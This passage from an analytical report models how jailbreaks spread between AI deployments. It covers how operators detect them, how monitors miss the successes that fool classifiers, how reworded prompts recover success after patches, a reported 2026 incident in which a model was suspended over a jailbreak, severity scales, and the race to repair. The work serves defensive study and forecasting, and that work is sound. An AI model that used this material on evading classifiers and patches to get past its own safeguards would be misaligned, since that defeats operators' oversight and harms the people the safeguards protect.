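*r* is also unlikely to stay constant. A constant hazard fitted Ablon and Bogart's data reasonably well, but people probably search hardest just after a launch or after news of a jailbreak elsewhere. Some of the people Ablon and Bogart interviewed avoid even hinting at what they have found, because a hint that a flaw exists in a particular piece of code can be enough for an experienced developer to find it. An announcement that a jailbreak exists for A could likewise lead someone to find it for B, even if they learned only that it was worth looking for and not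 how it worked.

### How rediscovery inflates the apparent link

Suppose a forecaster knows λ and σ and wants to estimate the trial rate *m* from past arrivals. In the first case, holders try the jailbreak on B once every 200 days, and rediscovery shortens the mean arrival time to 16.2 days. A forecaster who assumes that every arrival was an importation will attribute this speed to more frequent trials and estimate one every 18 days, which makes the estimated link between A and B 11 times too strong.

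The error would matter if B's operator acted on it. Suppose the operator could cut holders' trials on B by 90%, for example by banning accounts known to share jailbreaks. The forecaster would predict that the mean arrival moves from day 16 to day 36, but it would move only to about day 19, because the ban doesn't stop people who find the jailbreak themselves. Making B harder to jailbreak would help against both holders and independent finders.

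A similar mistake can make two deployments look connected when no one carries jailbreaks between them. If the deployments share a weakness and many people are probing each one, the same jailbreaks will turn up on both, often within weeks.

### Telling rediscovery from copying

Shared wording is the strongest evidence that someone carried a jailbreak from one place to another. Suppose copying and rediscovery seem equally likely at first, 60% of copied jailbreaks keep a distinctive passage from the original, and one independent jailbreak in 1,000 contains the same passage by chance. If the passage is present, the odds are 600 to 1 in favour of copying. If it is missing, there is still a 29% chance that someone copied the jailbreak and changed the text.

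General ideas leave much weaker traces. Someone may read about a type of role-play on a forum and write a new version from memory that shares no sentence with the original. If only 10% of copied jailbreaks kept the distinctive passage, a jailbreak without it would still have a 47% chance of having been copied, so an investigator would learn almost nothing from its absence. Shen and colleagues' edit-counting method treats a thorough rewrite as a new family, so an analyst who relied on it could mistake an importation for a rediscovery.

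Timing provides some evidence. If the jailbreak worked on B before anyone shared it outside A's users, copying from a public post is impossible. Otherwise, the model gives the probability that a first success on day *t* was a rediscovery:

*r*/(*r* + *m*σe^(λ*t*))

In the first worked case, this is 95% on day 5, 50% on day 35 and 18% on day 50. But the forecaster needs *r* and *m* to calculate it, and those are the numbers in doubt.

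Two teams discovering the same flaw at nearly the same time does not prove copying. Heartbleed had existed for a little over two years before two teams independently found it within days of each other. If each had found it at a random moment during that period, the chance of their discoveries falling within five days of each other would be only a little over 1%. People remember the case partly because the coincidence is striking, but shared tools or a sudden interest in the same code can also make independent discoveries cluster. A new model release could have the same effect on jailbreaks.

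An investigator should also look for a published source, such as a research paper or an old forum post, that both finders could have read. If both used it, neither copied the other, but their finds are not fully independent. Closing every route between deployments A and B would not have stopped the jailbreak from reaching both.

Automated searches make the distinction harder to draw. Google runs software that tests Chrome for flaws. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when this software and an outsider found the same flaw, even if both used similar tools, but not when the software found the same flaw twice. An earlier version of their study included some duplicates of that kind, and its rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher. Someone counting jailbreaks would need a similar rule for two people who ask the same AI model to search A and B and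 get the same technique.

Good records can sometimes show whether two people found the same flaw independently. OpenSSL's list of flaws joins two finders' names with "and" if they worked together and with "&" if they found the flaw separately. Public collections of jailbreaks are rarely this precise, and someone who copied a jailbreak may claim it as original.

Testers might be able to measure *r* without deciding the origin of every jailbreak. A tester who finds one and tells only the operator could record when it first appears from another source, much as Ablon and Bogart did with secret exploits. Unless the jailbreak had leaked, every such appearance would be a rediscovery. But a responsible operator will try to fix the weakness, and a quick fix would end the measurement before most rediscoveries could happen.

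## How would an operator know that a jailbreak had arrived?

Every quantity in the jailbreak model, from the trial rate to the rate of rediscovery, can be measured only if someone notices when a jailbreak works. Health authorities face a similar problem with infections, but symptoms help them. People who feel ill see a doctor, a laboratory test identifies the disease, and the doctor or laboratory must report the case if the disease is officially notifiable. In general, the worse an infection is, the more likely someone is to notice it.

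A completely successful jailbreak is often harder to detect than a clumsy attempt that sets off a classifier, because the successful one can look like an ordinary conversation.

### What an operator can see

Operators have several sources of information, each with a rough equivalent in disease surveillance.

| Source | Nearest equivalent for diseases | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | A screening test | Jailbreaks that fool the classifier |
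| Log review | Testing stored blood samples | Exchanges that look harmless, and anything already deleted |
| User reports | Patients who see a doctor | Users who wanted the harmful answer |
| Bounty submissions | Doctors' reports of notifiable diseases | Jailbreaks that people keep, sell or post instead |
| Watched forums | News of an outbreak abroad | Private sharing, and whether the jailbreak works on this deployment |

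Some of these sources barely work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools built into Google's product and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. They also suggest that companies have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered, because a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence.

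Open-weight models are harder still to monitor. When people run one on their own computers, as some members of criminal forums now do, no company has a log of what they ask. The developer can test whether a jailbreak works on the model but cannot find out when someone first used the jailbreak or how many people have used it.

### Monitors mostly catch failures

Suppose holders try a jailbreak on deployment B 1,000 times and, as in the worked cases, 300 of the attempts succeed. B's classifier flags 95% of the failures, and B's staff notice 1% of the successes. The operator's records then contain 665 failures and three successes. An estimate of the transfer probability σ from those records would be 0.4% instead of 30%.

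The failures can still serve as a warning. In the middle worked case, where each holder tries the jailbreak on B once every 20 days, on average the first flagged failure comes on day 12 and the first success on day 17. Staff who investigated the failure promptly might have time to prepare a fix.

But this assumes that every trial has the same independent chance of working. If transfer is instead fixed for each jailbreak, one that works on B never fails there, so it never produces this warning. All the flags come from jailbreaks that don't work on B as currently worded. Real jailbreaks are somewhere in between, but the most reliable ones will tend to produce the fewest failures.

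### How late the first detection can be

The arrival-time formula can also forecast when an operator will first notice a success. If staff notice each success with probability *p*, noticed successes occur at *p* times the rate of all successes, so *pσ* replaces σ. In the middle worked case, *a* is 0.15. If staff notice 1% of successes, *a* falls to 0.0015, and the formula (1/λ)e^*a* E₁(*a*) gives a mean of 59 days until the first noticed success.

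| Share of successes noticed | Mean date of first noticed success | Average number of successes by then |
|---|---|---|
| All | Day 17 | 1 |
| 50% | Day 22 | 2 |
| 10% | Day 37 | 10 |
| 1% | Day 59 | 100 |
| 0.1% | Day 82 | 1,000 |

At a 1% detection rate, the operator therefore learns of the jailbreak six weeks after it first worked. Until then, having detected nothing is only weak evidence that no jailbreak has arrived. By day 40, the jailbreak has worked about eight times on average and has almost certainly worked at least once, but the chance that staff have noticed anything is only 8%.

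Slower spread makes the delay longer. If the number of holders grew half as fast, the first success would come on day 24 and the first detection on day 105. If growth stopped on day 39, at 50 holders, the jailbreak would succeed on B about five times a week, and B's staff would notice one success every 133 days.

The table's figures also depend on each success giving staff a new, independent chance to notice. A jailbreak that got past a classifier once will probably get past it again, so a detection rate of 1% could instead mean that staff always notice one jailbreak in a hundred and never notice the other 99. Waiting for more successes would not reveal those 99. To catch them, the operator would need a second kind of monitoring that fails for different reasons, such as tests of what a prompt does rather than how it looks.

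### Changes in detection distort growth estimates

A constant detection rate, even a low one, doesn't distort the measured growth rate. If staff notice 1% of successes every week, the number they notice doubles as often as the total. But if the detection rate changes, the growth rate of noticed successes is the true growth rate plus the growth rate of the detection rate.

Suppose successes on B grow at 0.1 per day, doubling every week. Over 30 days, B's operator steadily improves its monitoring, and the share of successes it notices rises from 1% to 10%. This adds ln(10)/30, or 0.077 per day, to the growth rate of noticed successes, which then double every four days. If the share instead falls from 10% to 1%, perhaps because people reword the jailbreak to avoid attention, noticed successes double only once a month.

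| Detection over 30 days | Apparent growth rate | Forecast arrival at a third deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.100 per day | Day 17 |
| Rises from 1% to 10% | 0.177 per day | Day 12 |
| Falls from 10% to 1% | 0.023 per day | Day 34 |

The last column gives forecasts for a third deployment that holders try as often as they try B, with the same σ. The jailbreak is the same in every row. Even a jailbreak that was not spreading would seem to double every nine days while the monitoring improved.

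Changes in detection and reporting are common. A new classifier, a new bounty programme or a week of news coverage can raise the number of jailbreaks an operator hears about. The operator can partly correct for this by running its old and new classifiers on the same logs to see how much of the increase comes from the new classifier, but it cannot do the same for bounty submissions.

### Ten months of jailbreaks, partly simulated

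*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from using a company's real traffic, so they assembled a substitute dataset covering February to December 2023. It contains 19,650 harmless prompts, which real users had sent to a public chatbot, and about 3,900 jailbreaks.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after manual checks removed most of its entries. Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 using 188 archived copies of the website JailbreakChat, where users voted for or against each jailbreak. They used the votes to guess which jailbreaks people were using. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from a list of 76. On average, half the draws represented novices, who were more likely to pick jailbreaks with high vote totals, and half represented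 experienced users, who followed the jailbreaks gaining votes fastest. They then added a harmful request from a separate list to each jailbreak that lacked one.

This stream is useful for testing detectors, but it cannot show how jailbreaks spread. Piet and colleagues treated the day a jailbreak's votes peaked as the day it first appeared and discarded the earlier votes, which removed the early growth that an importation model needs. The votes also measure popularity on one website, and nobody knows how closely that popularity matched actual use.

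A detector was trained on the first month of data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose gradually from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. A count of detected jailbreaks would hardly change, since the detector still caught over 94% of them. But if a deployment relied on this detector to block jailbreaks, about 27 times as many would get past it for the same number of attempts.

Retraining the detector solved most of the problem. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were all correct. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000, this method caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on labels made by people did no better than retraining on the detector's own labels.

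The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly and the first version of the detector was already accurate. When Piet and colleagues trained that version on a week of data instead of a month, retraining it on its own labels helped much less, and at one setting did slightly worse than not retraining. The stream was also fairly easy, since each of the 76 simulated jailbreaks appeared about 40 times on average, with different requests attached, and the researchers assumed nobody was trying to evade the detector.

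### Detecting jailbreaks by what they do

Piet and colleagues also built a second monitor that ignores how a prompt looks:

1. It selects prompts that received a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request.
3. The monitor combines the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

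The behaviour-based monitor addresses the bias towards failures because it starts from successful jailbreaks. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on new kinds. For two types of automated attack that were absent from the stream, it caught 79% and 51% of the attacks that produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

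If those were the chances of noticing each success in the middle worked case, the behaviour-based monitor would make its first detection between days 19 and 22, and the retrained detector between days 34 and 37. Both are much earlier than day 59, although the estimate again treats repeated uses of one jailbreak as independent.

False alarms limit how far an operator can rely on such a monitor. If a deployment receives a million harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks a day, a monitor that flags 1% of the harmless prompts raises 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the monitor to find possible new threats for human analysts.

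The first step can also miss a jailbreak if the person using it asks for something mild. Piet and colleagues expect that the monitor would soon catch a widely used jailbreak on a later use. That is reasonable for an operator who wants to fix the jailbreak, but the recorded arrival date would be later than the true one. The monitor also replays suspected jailbreaks on a different model, so it could miss one that works only on the operator's model.

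### The suspension of Fable 5

Outside reports were enough to alert Anthropic to the best-known jailbreak of 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that on the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials to share a report on how Amazon researchers had gotten past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

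On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

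On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations, including federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

These accounts leave the arrival date uncertain. Amazon's researchers must have succeeded by the evening of June 11, but neither Anthropic nor Axios gives the date of their first success or mentions whether Anthropic's monitoring had flagged it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that several companies had jailbroken the model. If so, they might have learned the method from each other or found it independently, and an importation model would treat those two cases very differently.

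### The dispute over severity

Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic initially called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including its Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the method had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

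Many security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter against the restrictions that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

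A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the government did not consider other models national security threats, because none was as capable as Mythos.

Anthropic and the government were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The government seems to have worried more about what else a bypass might unlock in such a capable model, which the tests cannot settle. Anthropic says the method revealed none of the model's unique abilities, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

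Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, so flag counts on Fable 5 from before June 12 and after July 1 are not directly comparable. A rise could come from more attempts or from the stricter classifier.

### A scale for severity

After the episode, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores.

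| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

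If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0, since other models could do the same work.

The capability score depends on when someone assesses the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. Today every scanner detects it, so the same answer from the same model would score zero. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would complicate tracking severe jailbreaks over time. Their number could fall because other models had improved,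 even if people were finding and using jailbreaks as often as before. A consistent series would have to score old and new jailbreaks against the same baseline.

CNAS proposed different axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works in long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Neither scale counts the people who have a jailbreak, but the last axis, which CNAS calls diffusion, comes closest. It ranges from a jailbreak that only one sophisticated team can reproduce to a prompt that anyone can copy.

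In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. A shared scale would make reports from different companies easier to compare, but it would not correct for differences in how hard each company looks for jailbreaks.

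### Who gets told about a jailbreak

As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them, and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The law firm Steptoe lists reporting malicious use among the conditions of the model's return. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

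These promises are weaker than the rules for notifiable diseases. A doctor who diagnoses measles must report it, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to report. The promises also cover only the jailbreaks it finds, and they do not require it to tell other AI companies.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement, dating from March 2025, to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had successfully shared information covered by the agreement. This shows that the channel works, but not how many jailbreaks were shared or how quickly. The delay matters most for a forecast. If A's operator takes three weeks to pass on a jailbreak, B's operator in the middle worked case will, on average, hear about it four days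 after it first works on B.

Outside researchers may soon have a more direct way to warn operators. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to the CERT Coordination Center, which already passes reports of software flaws to the companies affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early project that depends on AI companies choosing to take part. They want an independent clearinghouse to go further by notifying every affected company at the same time and publishing how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

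CNAS would have the government do much of this work by reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it on models across the industry. Unlike any operator's logs, these tests would measure how well one jailbreak transfers to many deployments, including those where nobody has noticed it yet.

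## What should a defender forecast, and how could a forecast be tested?

An operator that learns of a new jailbreak can try it on its own system within minutes, whereas a city can't safely release a virus to see how many residents fall ill. Trying the jailbreak measures the transfer probability σ, which ranged from zero to at least 50% between the leading systems in FAR.AI's tests, so this test can replace much of the forecast.

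### What a direct test settles

If a jailbreak works on deployment B 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Ruling a jailbreak out takes more attempts. After 300 failures in a row, B's operator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. In the middle worked case, where each holder tries the jailbreak on B once every 20 days, a success rate of 1% would delay the mean arrival from day 17 to day 47. The 1% bound applies only to the wordings and requests that the operator tried.

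The operator needs the technique itself to run the test. Even a thorough test does not show when people will start trying the jailbreak on B, how often they will try it or how they will reword it, so a forecast should concentrate on those questions.

### The race between arrival and repair

The operator of a deployment mainly needs to know whether the jailbreak will work there before the repair is ready. This is because a new classifier covers every conversation on the deployment as soon as the operator installs it, whereas vaccination protects people one at a time.

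Suppose B's operator hears of the jailbreak on day *L*, when it has not yet worked on B, and needs *R* days to repair the system. The chance that the jailbreak works first is

1 − exp(−*a*(e^(λ(*L* + *R*)) − e^(λ*L*)))

The table applies this to the middle worked case (*a* = 0.15, λ = 0.1). The repair times come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates the filter it sells to businesses. The table uses 16 hours for Sangfor's fastest automated update, 90 hours for its slowest manual retraining, and two weeks for roughly the longest the whole manual process used to take.

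| Time to repair | Operator hears on day 0 | Operator hears on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1% | 3% |
| 90 hours | 7% | 17% |
| Two weeks | 37% | 71% |

But if a public post creates 5,000 holders over a day, the jailbreak will almost certainly work before even the fastest repair. A faster repair still reduces the number of successes, from about 1,000 with a two-week repair to 240 with a 90-hour one and 17 with a 16-hour one. A useful forecast would therefore give the expected number of successes as well as the date of the first.

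Such a forecast could help an operator decide whether to tighten its classifiers temporarily, which would also block more harmless requests. If one dangerous answer could do great harm, the operator should probably tighten them whatever the forecast.

### Patches and the variants that escape them

The best-documented patch was made to GPT-3.5 in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested their 55 jailbreak prompts on three versions of the model from that year. The average success rate was 69% on the March version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The November version still answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak about as often as the earlier versions did. It also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they came with one of the blocked prompts. OpenAI had apparently targeted the prompts rather than the harmful requests.

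Rewording a prompt can get past this kind of patch, as the earlier example of changing a tenth of the words showed. For the most effective prompts, changing 5% of the words raised the best success rate from 0.477 to 0.778, but changing 1% raised it only to 0.517.

Typical prompts recovered less. Their average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8% with 5% of the words changed and to 27.9% with 10% changed, still far below the 67% of the June version. But on average, it took fewer than ten attempts to find a rewording that did better than the original.

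Forecasters should therefore treat a repair as a large cut in σ for the original wording and a smaller, uncertain cut for its variants.

### How quickly operators can respond

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a defence can reduce the success rate of both known jailbreak strategies and new variants. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers used these to retrain a filter that screens users' requests. Averaged over three models, this method, the best of five tested, reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for unseen variants. It refused only slightly more harmless requests.

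If B's operator could make the same cuts on day 0 of the middle worked case, the mean arrival would move from day 17 to day 68 for the original strategy and to day 41 for variants. The delay for variants is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the variants themselves and nobody was adapting to the new filter. They warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks to evade it. They also consider rapid response less suitable where a single harmful answer could cause substantial damage.

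Later work tried to automate the discovery of new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that LlamaGuard-8B, used as a fixed filter, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of the same requests in three disguised forms. The paper's own filter flags prompts that differ from its training data and learns from them. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, though these counts don't measure the hours an operator would need.

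Ming and colleagues later tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's filter. AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two of them, both types of misinformation that looked like ordinary text.

Their own system has been in commercial use since April 2026. In about two months Sangfor needed to add 15 new threats to its filter, and the system handled 14 of them without staff having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. A typical update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

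These times exclude some delays that matter in the race, because staff must first discover the threat and collect at least 30 examples, and the finished update must pass a release review. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks. The updated filter also worked well on separately produced versions of three published attacks, but the researchers did not test whether people could get past it by rewording attacks.

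Repairing Claude Fable 5 took longer. Eighteen days after the government's order, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocks Amazon's method, though part of that time was spent reviewing the evidence with officials. Repairs can realistically take less than a day or more than two weeks, so an operator should use its own past repair times in a forecast.

### Forecasting without a model of spread

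A survival model estimates the hazard of a first success from the history of earlier jailbreaks. It starts with a baseline hazard and multiplies it by a factor for each measured predictor, such as whether the jailbreak is public or has passed a direct test. Suppose the baseline is 0.02 per day, a public post multiplies it by ten, and a failed direct test divides it by ten. The chance of a success within a week is then 13% for a private, untested jailbreak, 75% for a public, untested one, and 13% for a public one that failed the test. The model doesn't require a count of holders, but fitting it requires enough past cases to estimate each factor.

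Software security has a similar, large forecasting system called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a known software flaw in the next 30 days. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), its inputs include descriptions of the flaw, signs of published attack code, and attacks recorded by sensors and decoy computers. A machine-learning model finds which of these features were associated with past exploitation and updates the scores daily. The system does not need information about how attackers pass techniques to each other.

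The current version, EPSS v5, came out on June 15, 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that v5 scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking 1.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, independently tested the previous version of EPSS. They counted how many flaws that later appeared on the US government's list of known exploited flaws would have been among the 5% with the highest EPSS scores. For flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 of 40. The top 5% by severity included five, and a random 5% would have included about two. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, the top 5% by EPSS included three of 11 and the top 5% by severity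 included four, although the severity count could have been anywhere from one to five depending on how the researchers broke ties.

EPSS is useful but still misses many of the flaws that matter. A jailbreak version would start with much less data. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited each month, while jailbreaks have neither a shared catalogue nor a network of sensors. A 30-day forecast window would also be too long for jailbreaks that stop working after a week.

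The Hawkes processes described earlier are a further option if the dates of posts and trials are available.

| Method | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Importation model | Growth rate, trial rate, transfer probability | Probability of a first success by each date, and the effect of changing an input |
| Survival model | Features and dates of past jailbreaks, including those that never arrived | Probability of a first success by each date |
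| Hawkes process | Dates of posts in each venue and of trials on each deployment | Expected number of further posts or trials, and their likely causes |
| EPSS-style model | Features of many jailbreaks and records of their use | Probability of use within a fixed period |

A survival model could use the importation model's expected number of trials as one of its predictors, which would show whether that number improves the forecast.

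### Designing a fair test

A test would need records from several operators about the same jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, an operator would record:

- when it learned of the jailbreak and how
- the result of its direct test
- the first trial and the first success in its logs
- when it installed a repair
- the period its logs cover and how it searched them

First trials are worth recording separately from first successes because they happen earlier, and on a well-protected deployment they may be the only events. A defender can also use them to test the part of the importation model that concerns people's behaviour, even if the jailbreak never works.

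Operators miss many successful jailbreaks, so they should measure their own detection rate. Staff could try known jailbreaks on their own system at random times and count how many the monitoring catches. The test of the forecast should also score results separately for operators with high and low detection rates, since a late arrival date might only reflect poor monitoring.

Forecasters must submit their forecasts before the outcome is known, using only information available at that point. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw whose EPSS score was 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days. Using the later score as the first week's forecast would make EPSS look far better than it was. They avoided this error by rebuilding each score from archived data as it stood on the decision date. Operators should likewise keep dated copies of forum statistics, traffic figures and test results.

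A simple way to score a full probability distribution is to check it every day for 30 days. Each day's error is the difference between the forecast probability that the jailbreak has worked by then and the outcome (1 if it has worked, 0 if not). The score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better. This is a daily version of the continuous ranked probability score.

The next table shows scores for three forecasts under two possible outcomes. The first baseline assumes immediate arrival, and the second uses the 2023 average lag of 23 days between venues as if it were a lag between deployments.

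| Forecast | First success on day 12 | No success by day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume immediate arrival | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Use the average past lag (23 days) | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Importation model, middle worked case | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The importation model does best if the jailbreak arrives, but slightly worse than the forecast based on the past lag if it doesn't. The model treats trials as independent, so it gives a 94% chance of a success by day 30 even if none occurs. A fair comparison therefore needs many jailbreaks, including those that fail to transfer.

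Leaving out the jailbreaks that have not arrived would make the average lag look much too short. Suppose an operator follows 100 jailbreaks for 30 days. Thirty start working, after an average lag of ten days, and the other 70 still do not work at the end. Counting all 100, the operator has observed 30 successes in 2,400 days of waiting (30 × 10 + 70 × 30), a hazard of 0.0125 per day. If that hazard stayed constant, the mean wait would be 80 days.

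If forecasters predict whether a jailbreak will succeed before the operator repairs the weakness, a jailbreak that the operator blocks before it succeeds counts as one that did not arrive. Dropping these cases from the data would be a mistake, because operators probably repair the most threatening weaknesses first. If the logs end before day 30 for another reason, the jailbreak's status is unknown from then on. Analysts can score the known days and give extra weight to similar cases with complete records.

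The test should also include a third, stronger baseline that uses the full range of past lags and the share of jailbreaks that never arrived. Beating only the "assume immediate arrival" baseline is very weak evidence for an importation model, because that baseline does badly whenever a jailbreak fails to transfer.

### When would cross-use data prove their worth?

Cross-use data show how many of A's users also use B, and how often. To test whether these data improve forecasts, forecasters could fit the same survival model with and without them. Both versions would include the direct test, the number of people known to have the jailbreak, whether it is public and how many users B has. The data improve the forecast if the version that includes them scores better on new jailbreaks and deployments by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

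Both versions have to include B's total number of users. Popular deployments attract more trials from everyone, so without that number, cross-use data could seem useful only because they show which deployments are popular. As a further check, analysts could shuffle the cross-use figures among deployments of similar size. If shuffling doesn't make the forecasts worse, the links between particular deployments weren't improving them.

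The improvement may be small, and detecting it would then require a large sample. Suppose cross-use data improve the average score by 0.02, and the improvement varies between jailbreaks with a standard deviation of 0.15. The test would need about 440 jailbreaks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Ten products that share a model and safeguards would count as roughly one observation, because a jailbreak tends to work on all of them or none.

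A test should report results for private and public jailbreaks separately. After a jailbreak appears in a popular post, the first trial comes so quickly that cross-use data can hardly improve the forecast. The data are more likely to help while a jailbreak is circulating among a few people, which is also when its spread is hardest to observe.

### Sharing the data without spreading the jailbreak

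The analysis needs dates, counts and a way to tell which records concern the same jailbreak, but it doesn't need the jailbreak's text. A trusted clearinghouse could keep the text private and give each jailbreak a random identification number, under which operators would report their records. Operators could use Anthropic's draft severity scale to score how serious a jailbreak is and how easy it is to obtain, although the scale covers only cybersecurity.

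However, an operator that has never seen the jailbreak cannot search its logs for it. Sharing a fingerprint of the exact text would reveal little but would miss any reworded version. A fingerprint based on meaning could find rewordings, but someone might be able to reconstruct part of the original from it. It would probably be safer for the clearinghouse to give the text to a few named staff at each affected operator, who would test it, search the logs and return only the results.

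Even the dates can be sensitive. An attacker who saw a record showing that a jailbreak worked on B yesterday and that B has no repair yet would know where to look. The clearinghouse could hold back records until every affected operator has had time to respond, then publish only the number of days between events. Forecasters would have to register their predictions with the clearinghouse beforehand, so that they could not revise them during the delay.
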